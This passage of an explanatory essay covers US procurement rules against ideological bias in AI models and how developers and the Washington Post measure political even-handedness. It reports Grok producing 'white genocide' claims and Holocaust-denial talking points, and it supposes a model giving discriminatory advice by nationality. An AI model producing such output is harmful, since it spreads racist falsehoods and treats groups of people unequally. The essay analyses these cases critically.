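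Her worry has some basis. Trump had called Anthropic a radical-left, woke company after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and had temporarily ordered agencies to stop using them, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). But that dispute was about what the military could do with the models and had little to do with whether their answers were neutral.

The Pentagon has kept the stronger language. On 20 October, the day after the GSA's softer clause took effect, it sent its buyers templates for applying both principles and told them that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). One part of the government could therefore demand neutrality from a model while another demands reasonable efforts at accuracy from the same model.

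Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy instead criticised the policy as too weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she objects that sellers evaluate their own models and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Her main example is Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. Her organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers, but the government continued to expand its use of the model.

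Hickok also says language models have no mechanism for determining facts. That claim is too strong for systems that can look up sources and check their work, but her complaint about Grok doesn't depend on the claim. A rule against ideological bias loses much of its credibility if officials quarrel with one supplier over "woke" values and keep buying from another whose model has repeated racist conspiracy theories.

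### How developers measure even-handedness

The budget office's memo names one kind of bias test, which gives a model pairs of prompts on political topics. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs, such as a request to argue for a policy and another to argue against it. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough. By this measure Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed 95 percent of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 percent and Meta's Llama 4 66 percent.

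OpenAI had described a different test the month before. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and looked for five faults, including giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and inflaming or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any sign of political bias.

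The Washington Post reached a very different conclusion in 2026. According to 商傳媒's summary of the Post's analysis, which covered about 29 sensitive issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent, and never gave only right-leaning arguments.

The models had changed since the companies' tests, but the results could conflict even for the same model, because a model can argue equally well for both sides and still pick the same side whenever it is asked which is right. Anthropic's pairs mostly measure how evenly a model argues, while the Post measured something closer to which side it picks. Neither test shows whether the favoured answers were correct. If the evidence on some of the 29 issues mostly supports the left, a truthful model would lean left on those issues,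 and giving both sides equal space would mislead the reader.

Whoever writes such a test has to choose which questions have two respectable sides. Few people would want a model to argue equally well that the Holocaust did and didn't happen, so the test's authors leave that pair out or score it differently. Most would want equal treatment of arguments about tax rates. The questions people fight about fall between these two, and the score depends on which of them the test treats as having two respectable sides.

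These tests also measure fairness between political opinions, while Noble's subject is how a system depicts groups of people. A model could pass every political pair and still tell a woman to call the police about an Algerian but not about an Italian. The same method would catch this if the pairs named different nationalities or used two dialects. The memo lets agencies ask sellers for such results but doesn't require them to.
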